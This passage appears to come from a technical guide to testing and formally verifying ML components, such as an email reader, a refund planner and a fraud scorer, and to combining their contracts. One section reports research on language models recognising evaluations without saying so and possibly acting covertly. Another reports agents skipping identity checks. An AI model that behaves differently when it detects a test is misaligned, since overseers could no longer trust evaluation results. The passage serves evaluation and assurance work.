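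If the reader gets every email right, every term in that sum is zero and the formula shows no correlation. The engineers must then either take ρ from an earlier test that contained failures or count customers instead of emails. If the reader makes no mistakes for any of 300 customers, they can conclude that it makes a mistake for at most 1% of customers, whatever the correlation.

Running the same email repeatedly creates the same problem. Ten runs on each of 300 emails measure how much the reader's output varies on those emails, but they are not 3,000 independent cases.

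### Tests that need no answer key

If each clerk spends two minutes on an email, labelling 2,995 emails takes about 200 hours. *Metamorphic testing*, which dates from 1998, can find errors without these labels. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If the original input x and the changed input x′ are related by R₁, the outputs f(x) and f(x′) must be related by R₂. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines a fault as a case where R₁ holds but R₂ does not.

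The email about the two mugs, in which a customer asks for half of €80 back, provides several such tests:

| Change to the email | Required effect on the record |
|---|---|
| replace 80 with 120 | the amount rises by half |
| replace the order number | only the order number changes |
| put the whole email in capitals | nothing changes |
| add "Thanks for your help" | nothing changes |

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that someone has to define each relation only once, and software can then apply it to any number of inputs. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool with 36 ready-made relations for language models. The fraud scorer's contract is also such a relation, since its score must not fall when only the amount rises. Testing thousands of random pairs may reveal a counterexample, but it can't show that none exists.

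A broken relation shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but only if the change to the input had the intended meaning. A tester who adds "I'll keep the broken one" to the email, for example, may have changed what the customer wants. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that violations may need further analysis.

Passing is weaker evidence. A reader that always recorded the full price would pass the first test, even though it would record 80 and 120 when the right amounts are 40 and 60. These tests can find faults with little effort before the clerks begin, but the shop still needs the clerks to get a failure rate.

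### Checking recorded runs against the prompt

The planner's contract also covers how it reaches a result, such as whether it checks the policy before paying. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, which looks for violations of such rules in recorded runs. A language model extracts the rules stated explicitly in a run's system prompt and tool schemas, such as required wording, the order of actions, forbidden sequences of tool calls and permitted values. It also predicts a plan and a final state from the customer's task. Other calls to the model then compare the run with each group of rules and score it from 0 to 100. The total is a weighted average of these scores, capped at the lowest score on the most important groups.

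Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 recorded runs from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Xiao and colleagues tested their contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a perfect outcome in 58 of its runs but broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of those (83%). As in Xiao and colleagues' tests, the most common violation was a minor one, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Other violations were more serious. In seven cases, o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity, which neither of the other two models did.

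AgentPex is less useful for predicting whether a run ends correctly. Given a randomly chosen failed run and a randomly chosen successful one, its score for output rules ranks them correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People checked 13 of the violations it reported and found no false alarms. Even if those 13 were a random sample, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% under the zero-failure rule.

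At about $0.019 per run, checking all 10,000 of the shop's monthly emails would cost about $190. The shop would still have to compare the extracted rules with the contract. AgentPex tests a run against the prompt, so it would not detect that the planner broke a contract requirement if an engineer forgot to put that requirement in the prompt.

### When a language model marks the answers

A language model can also replace the clerks as judge of the reader's records, but it makes mistakes of its own. Let R be the reader's true failure rate. The judge flags a wrong record with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and a correct one with probability FPR (the false positive rate). The share of records it flags is then, on average,

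R_J = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R.

Suppose the true error rate R is 1 in 1,000, and the judge flags 90% of errors (TPR) and 1% of correct records (FPR). The judge then flags about 10.9 records in 1,000, and about 10 of these are false alarms. A judge that raised no false alarms but caught only half of the errors would make the reader's error rate look half as high as it is.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the result by solving this equation for the true rate:

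R = (R_J − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

One method estimates the judge's error rates from a smaller set that people have also labelled, and its confidence interval allows for the uncertainty in both sets. In one example, about 200 human labels give an interval just under ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide might be enough to compare the politeness of two chatbots, but not to check a limit of 0.1%.

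For a pass-or-fail decision, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the contract's limit into a limit on flagged records, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the judge. With the judge above, the converted limit is 10.9 in 1,000. If the clerks estimated FPR from 1,000 correct records and the judge marked another 100,000 records, the limit would drop to about 5.7 in 1,000. The judge wrongly flags 10 in 1,000 of a perfect reader's records, so a perfect reader would almost certainly fail. To give a perfect reader an even chance of passing, the clerks would have to label more than 33,000 correct records, over ten times as many as they need for a test without a judge.

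For rare errors, the judge works better as a filter. The clerks check every record it flags and count only real errors. Each email then adds an error to the count with probability 0.9R, and the zero-failure rule requires 3,328 emails. If the reader makes no mistakes and the judge's FPR is 1%, the clerks have only about 33 records to check.

This calculation assumes that the judge catches at least 90% of errors. The engineers could test this by planting errors in correct records. If the judge finds 29 out of 29, they can be 95% confident that it meets the 90% threshold, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The judge's test and the reader's test each have up to a 5% chance of misleading, so the combined result has only 90% confidence.

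The judge's error rates may also change when the shop changes the reader's model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one model judge two others on biology questions. TPR − FPR (which is the same whether failures or correct answers count as positives) was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler also found that applying one model's correction to both could make the better model look worse there, with apparent confidence. The shop should therefore remeasure the judge's error rates for each new reader.

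### Why a passed test may not hold in use

The emails the reader handles in use can differ from those in the test. Suppose it fails on 1 in 2,000 simple emails and 1 in 100 emails that mention several items. If 5% of emails mention several items, the overall failure rate is just under 1 in 1,000. If a Christmas sale raises their share to 15%, the rate nearly doubles, even though the reader hasn't changed. Testing each type separately lets the engineers recalculate the rate when the mix changes, but it doesn't help with a type of email that never appeared in the sample.

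Customers can also try again, which a test of single emails does not measure. If a false claim has a 2 in 1,000 chance of success each time, someone who sends 100 versions has about an 18% chance of getting money. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk from repeated attempts depends heavily on whether a failure erases the agent's progress. They consider a four-step task, an agent that fails all ten tests at each step, and a 1% limit on the probability that it ever completes the task. The tests support that limit for at least 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that success rates in use are no higher than those measured in the tests, and the tests cannot check that.

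Reusing the same test cases is a different problem. Suppose the reader gets 4 of 3,000 emails wrong, and the engineers edit its prompt until it gets them all right. The perfect score mainly shows that they fixed those four emails. Testing every version on new emails doesn't fully solve this. If the engineers try 20 prompts that each fail on 1 email in 1,000, and test each on a new sample of 2,995, the chance that at least one passes without an error is 64%. They should use one set of emails for development and keep another for a single test of the final version. If that version fails and they change it, they need a new test set.

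A language model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment and often identified their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones.

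Models that recognise a test don't always say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, version 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and version 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But version 4.5 mentioned being tested without being asked 11.0% of the time, and version 4.6 did so 2.3% of the time. A reviewer who searched only the models' written reasoning would have concluded that the newer version recognised fewer tests.

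Donnelly and colleagues also trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal states. None of the three families of methods they tried predicted it reliably. The effect of recognition on behaviour is uncertain. They cite one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such thoughts had at most small effects on the answers.

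The shop can at least avoid obvious clues that the planner is being tested, such as a customer called "Test User" or a payment tool with "mock" in its description. It can also run the planner on live emails while a clerk makes the actual payments. If the planner makes clearly more mistakes on these emails than it did in the test, the test result does not describe its behaviour in use, whether because the planner recognised the test or because the emails changed.

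### Failures too rare to measure

Some requirements set maximum failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of about ten billion hours before it fails. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

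Some systems receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly, as Butler and Finelli accept in principle. They calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. But they also point out that someone has to determine whether each answer is right. For the refund agent, a limit of one wrong record in a million would require about three million emails handled without a wrong record, and about 200,000 hours of the clerks' time.

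Another reply is to have several versions of the program vote, so that one can fail without harm. But this makes the predicted failure rate very small only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Testing each step separately can reduce the number of tests needed when harm requires several steps to fail in sequence. Under Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' model, eight tests without a failure at each of four steps are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of all four failing in a single run is at most 1 in 10,000. Testing the whole sequence directly would take 29,956 runs without a failure. But the limit on each step's failure rate must hold whatever happened in the earlier steps. If one misleading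 email can defeat all four checks, the 32 tests don't support the conclusion.

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. The shop should therefore avoid giving a learned component a requirement that testing cannot show it meets, and where possible should enforce that requirement in ordinary code, as it already does with the €200 limit.

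## Proving that a network meets its contract

The fraud scorer is small enough that engineers can try to prove that its score never falls when only the refund amount rises. The proof would cover all permitted inputs at once, whereas sampling cannot show that the property always holds.

For a network f with assumption A and guarantee G, the claim to prove is:

for every input x, if A(x) holds, then G(x, f(x)) holds.

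A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a network meets its contract by searching for a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the contract. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the result by running the network on that input. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the contract. If it runs out of time, the contract may or may not hold. Verifiers usually print "sat" for a counterexample and "unsat" for a proof, because they check whether any input satisfies the description of a counterexample.

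### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks are built from weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one output, y:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 − h2

The assumption is that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the guarantee is y ≥ 0.

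*Bound propagation* computes limits on each value from the limits on the values before it. Since x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so does h1. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, h2 lies between 0 and 1. Therefore y is at least 0 − 1 = −1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the guarantee. For y to reach −1, h1 would have to be 0 while h2 was 1. That is impossible, because h1 = 0 requires x1 = 0 and h2 = 1 requires x1 = 1. Bound propagation doesn't rule this case out because the intervals don't record that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs.

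A verifier can keep some of that record by using straight lines in place of fixed numbers. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. The sum x1 + x2 is never negative, so h1 is exactly x1 + x2. Together these give

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + 3·x2 − 1)/2 ≥ −1/2.

The bound has improved from −1 to −1/2, at little extra cost, but it still doesn't prove y ≥ 0.

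The remaining error comes from h2, because x1 − x2 can have either sign. So the verifier splits the problem in two:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2, and y = 2·x2, which is at least 0.
- If x1 < x2, then h2 = 0, and y = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.

Every permitted input belongs to one of the two cases, and the guarantee holds in both, so the proof is complete. *Branch and bound* repeats this procedure. The verifier computes bounds for each case, discards the cases where the bounds prove the guarantee, and splits the rest again.

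Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with n undecided ReLUs may need up to 2ⁿ cases. Good bounds reduce this number by showing that many ReLUs, such as h1 here, never change sign and so need no split.

Verifiers can also split the input ranges. In the example, cutting both ranges into 100 parts gives 10,000 squares, and simple interval bounds on each square then prove y ≥ −0.01. But each additional input multiplies the number of pieces by 100. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs (three colour values per pixel), so the number of pieces would have more than 6,000 digits. Real verifiers split only where the bounds are too loose, but the method still works best for networks with few inputs.

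### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware, and they explored replacing it with 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. They consider this insufficient for the networks, which could still give wrong advice between the tested points.

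Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It gives a score to each of five possible advisories, and the lowest score is the best. One of the properties Katz and colleagues checked is that if the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. In symbols, for every input,

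if ρ ≥ d, v_own ≥ a and v_int ≤ b, then s_clear ≤ c,

where ρ is the distance, v_own and v_int are the speeds of the two aircraft, s_clear is the score, and a, b, c and d are fixed thresholds.

With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ possible cases. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, their program, Reluplex, avoids splitting most ReLUs into cases. It treats the network's sums as linear equations and represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output. At first it lets these variables take values that don't match the ReLU function. It then corrects the mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into cases only after correcting it five times. Once it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds on the variables often determined the cases for all the others.

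Reluplex proved the property above for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours in total, and timed out on the other four. On eight simpler questions with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory under similar conditions. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. Katz and colleagues considered this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The fault was therefore in the requirement. Engineers writing a contract for a trained network should expect some faults of this kind, and should examine a counterexample before deciding whether to change the network or the contract.

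These proofs concern single advisories. Whether the aircraft stays clear of the intruder depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft flies, so staying clear is a property of the whole control loop.

### What verifiers can solve in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers each year in a competition, VNN-COMP. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In 2025, eight teams entered and the organisers ranked seven tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won both years. It combines linear bounds, like the straight line above, with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors.

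A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, whereas some of the original runs took days or never finished.

The winner's results differ widely between benchmarks, which are sets of related problems:

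| Benchmark | Task | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP | sorting sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| cGAN | generating road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95.2% |
| VGGNet16 | recognising images | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | recognising images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
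| CIFAR-100 | recognising images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% |
| Traffic signs | recognising road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 80.0% |
| ViT | recognising images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 has the largest network and a perfect score, while the ViT networks have fewer than 80,000 weights and the lowest score in the table.

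The number of inputs that can vary is part of the explanation. In some VGGNet16 problems only one pixel can vary, and the cGAN networks have millions of weights but only five inputs.

A network's architecture also affects how hard it is to verify. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so one split makes it exact. The ViT networks are transformers, the type of network used in language models. Transformers also multiply computed values together and use curved functions such as the exponential. Splitting tightens the bounds on a curve but never makes them exact. The traffic-sign networks use functions that jump between −1 and 1, and on these networks α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples but proved no properties.

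Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The Relusplitter benchmark makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its ReLUs can receive either positive or negative inputs, while keeping the network's outputs the same.

The percentages also depend on the choice of problems. The ViT benchmark excludes problems that a basic method could solve and those with easily found counterexamples. The 61.5% is therefore a result on hard cases and would probably be higher on a random selection.

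Many of the image problems cover a very small range of inputs. The ViT problems allow each colour value in one photograph to change by 1/255 of its range. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for robot vision, the permitted camera movement can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof does not cover other photographs. The ACAS Xu properties are much more useful to a reviewer because they cover whole ranges of distances and speeds.

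### The distance to a frontier language model

The reader and the planner are far too large for these methods to verify. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many as the VGGNet16 network. It had 96 layers, while the ViT networks have two or three. The team behind NeuralSAT, another competing tool, has begun work on GPT models, but none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a model that writes text.

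The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to language. An existing language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with one hidden layer sorts the lists into two classes. Each box encloses the lists for several rewordings of one sentence, and the verifier checks whether the small network gives every point in the box the same class. The benchmark's perfect score covers only the small network, because the verifier never analyses the language model. A new rewording whose numbers fall outside the box has no guarantee, and some points inside the box may correspond to no sentence.

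The contract is the other obstacle, and a faster verifier would not remove it. The reader's guarantee refers to the answer on which two clerks agree, which no formula over the model's inputs and outputs expresses. The guarantee also permits one wrong record in 1,000, while these proofs concern properties that hold for every input. The shop should therefore rely on sampling and checks in ordinary code for the reader and the planner.

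### Comparing two runs of the same network

The fraud scorer is a more promising candidate, but a counterexample to its contract consists of two requests, so a verifier has to consider two runs of the scorer at once. A counterexample to the ACAS Xu property above needed only one input.

VNN-LIB, the language in which researchers write problems for verifiers, originally had no direct way to compare two runs of a network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output, so people merged two copies into a larger network. The verifier then checked a file that nobody would deploy, and it could not reuse its results from one copy for the other.

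Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks and mark one as *equal-to* another, which requires both to be the same file. The central part of the scorer's query looks like this, with the refund amount as input 0:

```
(declare-network scorer
  (declare-input X float32 [1,5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network scorer_copy
  (equal-to scorer)
  (declare-input V float32 [1,5])
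  (declare-output W float32 [1,1]))

(assert (>= V[0,0] X[0,0]))
(assert (== V[0,1] X[0,1]))
(assert (== V[0,2] X[0,2]))
(assert (== V[0,3] X[0,3]))
(assert (== V[0,4] X[0,4]))
(assert (< W[0,0] Y[0,0]))
```

A complete query also needs a version line and the permitted range of each input. The assertions describe a counterexample in which the second amount is at least as high as the first, the other four inputs match, and the second score is lower. If the verifier prints "unsat", no such counterexample exists and the scorer meets this guarantee.

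The two copies have only six independent inputs between them, but the proof can still be difficult. If the verifier separately proves that each score lies between 0 and 100, it can prove from those ranges only that the second score is at most 100 points lower than the first. To prove more, it has to track how the two scores depend on the same inputs, as with h1 and h2 in the example.

Competition results give mixed evidence on how well this works. In a 2026 benchmark of such questions about the ACAS Xu networks, all 50 problems had counterexamples, and four tools found one for every problem. This shows that verifiers are good at refuting these properties, but not that they can prove them. But α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in NN4Sys, a benchmark for networks used in databases and video streaming. Some of those properties require a larger output for a larger input.

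The engineers could also build the scorer so that it needs no search. If the first-layer weights on the amount and all the weights in later layers are zero or positive, raising the amount can never lower the score, because it can't lower any weighted sum or ReLU output in the network. A reviewer can check this by reading the weights. The restriction may make the scorer worse at detecting fraud, so the engineers would have to compare it with an unrestricted network.

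Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and tools accepted incompatible variants of the format. Version 2.0 has a grammar and an exact mathematical meaning, which Roy and colleagues wrote out in Agda, a system for machine-checked proofs. Its queries can also refer to values inside a network, which is useful for proofs that rely on knowledge of the network's internals.

### From scaled numbers to real refunds

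The verified network is only part of the deployed scorer. Ordinary code turns a refund request into five scaled numbers before the network runs and turns the output into a score afterwards. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) writes the whole program as s(u ∘ f ∘ e), where e converts things in the world into the network's inputs, f is the network, u converts its output back, and s is the rest of the software. After proving a property of f, someone still has to show that it implies the desired property of u ∘ f ∘ e, and that this in turn implies the desired property of the whole program. The paper calls the mismatch between the network's numbers and the things they stand for the *embedding gap*.

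Suppose the conversion code reads "1.250,00" as 1.25. When a refund rises from €999 to €1,250, the network's input falls from 999 to 1.25, and the score may fall too. The proof is still correct, but the shop's fraud check fails on the largest refunds, which matter most.

*Vehicle* (2024) presents a language intended to close this gap. The engineer writes the property in real units, such as metres for a car controller, and the tool translates it into one form for training the network and another for verifying it. The tool can also export the verified property to a theorem prover for use in a proof about the surrounding program. The shop could write its contract in euros and include the conversion in the specification. It would still need to check that the deployed code performs the same conversion, but that code is ordinary software, which a reviewer can read and test.

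Contracts are harder to state for networks that take images, because no short formula turns "a car 20 metres ahead" into pixels. The cGAN benchmark uses a generator network to do this. The generator produces an image from a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the original distance. This allows the contract to be stated in metres and reduces the input from thousands of pixels to five numbers. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so its value depends on how closely they resemble real camera images.

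### Rounding and compressed weights

Computers round almost every calculation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Roy and colleagues note that many verifiers instead treat the network as a function over exact real numbers. VNN-LIB 2.0 accepts such proofs only if the person writing the query declares the values as *real*, and so acknowledges that rounding may invalidate the result. A reviewer can therefore see from the query whether the proof assumes exact arithmetic.

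The verifier's own calculations may also contain rounding errors. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 of its main calculation steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee a correct answer. PyRAT, one of the 2026 tools, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

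Rounding matters most when an output is close to the limit. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the conditions slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to meet its conditions exactly and ran the network in one fixed version of the software. If the output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use that result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. They admit that borderline cases can still give different results on other software.

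If the shop compresses the scorer's weights, the original proof does not apply to the compressed network. VNN-LIB 2.0 also has a declaration, *isomorphic-to*, for two networks with the same structure and different weights. A verifier can use it to prove that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than some ε. On a benchmark of 50 isomorphic pairs based on ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN produced proofs for 46 and counterexamples for the other four.

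Such a limit is enough to rescue a slightly weaker contract. Let s be the verified score and ŝ the deployed one, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε, whether through rounding or compression. If a′ is a higher amount than a, and the other inputs stay the same, then

ŝ(a′) ≥ s(a′) − ε ≥ s(a) − ε ≥ ŝ(a) − 2ε.

The deployed score can therefore fall by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.00005, the shop could change its contract to "the score never falls by more than 0.0001 when only the amount rises". Small falls cannot add up to a large one, because the limit applies to every pair of amounts, however far apart. A fall of 0.0001 hardly matters for a score between 0 and 100, but the original contract, which allows no fall, might be false for the deployed network.

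### Mistakes in the verifier

A counterexample is easy to check, but a reviewer who sees "unsat" has to trust the program that printed it, and these programs contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the safeNLP problems but scored zero on that benchmark because of penalties for 86 bad answers. Agate had 955 bad answers, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

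A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample. When tools disagree, the organisers accept "sat" (a counterexample exists) only if the tool's counterexample works. But a false "unsat" (no counterexample exists) goes unnoticed if no tool finds the real counterexample. Two benchmarks therefore test the verifiers. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, half with a counterexample and half without. SoundnessBench uses networks built to have counterexamples that standard searches struggle to find. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved all of SAT ReLU and 59 of the 60 problems in SoundnessBench, but was penalised on the other one.

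Without such tests, a high score can be misleading. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose false proofs. ACT also gave ten bad answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is weak evidence that verifiers can handle transformers.

An "unsat" result is not always a proof, either. SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs from samples and a search for extreme values. Its developer says its "unsat" results are unsound, meaning they can be wrong even if the program works as intended. It still solved 84% of the ACAS Xu problems without a penalty. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. The reviewer therefore needs to know both the tool and the method that produced the answer.

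The organisers' long-term goal is to require every "unsat" to come with a proof that a separate program can check. The reviewer would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier. Until that is common, the shop can run the scorer's query through two verifiers that work differently. It can also copy the scorer, alter some of the copy's weights until its score falls at a known amount, and run both verifiers on the faulty copy. If either verifier reports "unsat" for the copy, the shop should not accept that verifier's "unsat" for the real scorer.

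## Combining component guarantees into a system guarantee

The shop's requirement limits wrong refunds, while its contracts limit wrong records, wrong payment calls and falling fraud scores. Even if every test and proof succeeds, someone has to show that the contracts together imply the requirement. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, noticed that proposals for assuring perception components in automated driving lacked this step. The proposals covered the component's performance but did not connect it to the safety requirements for the whole vehicle.

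*Assume-guarantee reasoning* combines component guarantees into a system guarantee. For each assumption a component makes, the reviewer identifies what satisfies it, which must be another component's guarantee or something in the system's environment.

| Component | Assumption | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | one email in English, from a customer, about one order | the customers, and software that filters out other emails |
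| Planner | a correct record | the reader's guarantee |
| Planner | current order data | the order database |
| Planner | the shop's written refund policy | the shop's staff |
| Fraud scorer | five numbers, each within its stated range | the code that prepares the numbers |

An empty cell in the last column is a gap in the argument, and so is a supplier that delivers less than the assumption requires. For example, an order database that updates overnight supplies yesterday's data to a planner that assumes it has today's.

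The engineers can use the same comparison to decide when they can swap a component. In *ScenicProver*'s terms, a new contract *refines* an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A reader that also accepts Irish emails and makes half as many mistakes on English ones can replace the current reader. A reader that makes half as many mistakes but assumes that emails are under 200 words can't, because nothing in the shop limits the length of customers' emails.

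### Circular arguments

Suppose the reader uses the planner's notes on a customer to work out which order a vague email is about. The reader guarantees a correct record if the notes are correct, and the planner guarantees correct notes if the record is correct. Each guarantee satisfies the other component's assumption, but the argument is circular and proves nothing. A wrong note can lead to a wrong record, and then to another wrong note, without either component breaking its contract.

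Such circular reasoning is valid if each step depends only on earlier steps and the starting state is sound. If each record depends only on notes from earlier requests and the notes field starts empty, the first record is correct. That makes the first note correct, which makes the second record correct, and so on by induction. The reviewer therefore has to check the order of events and the starting state as well as the two contracts.

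This induction works only if the guarantees have no exceptions. If the reader and planner can each fail occasionally, one wrong note can spoil every later request from the same customer, and the share of customers with a wrong note may grow from month to month. This is another reason for the shop to close the notes field.

### Adding failure rates and confidence

Without the notes, the refund agent is a simple chain. The reader produces a wrong record for at most 0.1% of emails, and the planner makes a wrong payment call for at most 0.2% of correct records. So

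P(wrong refund) ≤ P(wrong record) + P(correct record, wrong call) ≤ 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003.

The sum counts every wrong record as a wrong refund, whatever the planner does with it, and it is a valid upper bound whether or not the two kinds of failure are related. *ScenicProver* uses an equivalent rule: if two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1.

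A limit of 3 in 1,000 leaves the shop's reserve of 2 in 1,000 for failures of the other suppliers in the table, and limits on those failures need evidence too. An audit might show that outdated records cause at most 1 wrong refund in 1,000 and that undetected emails outside the reader's domain cause at most 1 more.

The chances of a misleading test also add up, as they did for the reader and its judge. If the reader's and planner's limits each have 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. *ScenicProver* multiplies the confidences instead, which gives 90.25%, but this requires independent evidence, and the shop may have drawn both tests from the same emails. To reach 95% overall, the engineers could run each test at 97.5%. The reader would then have to handle 3,688 emails without a failure, and the planner 1,843 correct records, up from 2,995 and 1,497.

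A direct test of the whole agent would be much shorter. To support a limit of 5 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the shop needs only 598 emails in a row that lead to no wrong refund. This test also covers outdated records and causes nobody thought of. However, *ScenicProver* points out that any change to a system invalidates a test of the whole, whereas with separate contracts the engineers retest only the component they changed. Contracts also show which component to repair. The shop should do both, since the whole-agent test is short and can reveal a missing row in the table.

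### Backup checks and long chains

When two components check the same request, the calculation is different because harm occurs only if both fail. Suppose the fraud scorer misses 10% of frauds, and a language model that reads the email for signs of fraud also misses 10%. Multiplying these rates gives the share of frauds that get past both, 1%, only if the two checks miss frauds independently.

But suppose that 80 of every 1,000 frauds come from people who know what honest customers write and how much they usually claim. These requests have ordinary numbers and ordinary wording, so they get past both checks, and the combined miss rate is at least 8%. The correct formula is

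P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The shop can measure the last term by running the second check on known frauds that the scorer missed. Until then, it can claim only that the pair misses at most 10% of frauds, which is the miss rate of the better check alone.

Small failure rates add up in a chain. If the planner needs 20 tool calls for a complicated case and each goes wrong independently 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Adding the 20 rates also gives 2%, and this sum remains a valid upper bound if the failures are related. If failures tend to fall on the same difficult requests, fewer requests go wrong in total. When steps are tested separately, the 0.1% rate must hold whatever happened earlier in the chain. A tool call that works on fresh test cases may do worse after 15 others have filled the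 model's input with old results.

### Perception contracts

An email passes through the refund agent once, but in a car that steers by camera, each position estimate affects the steering, which changes the next image. A small error that always points the same way can push the car out of its lane, while larger errors in alternating directions may cancel out. Neither a per-image error rate nor an open-loop proof about the network's individual outputs distinguishes these cases.

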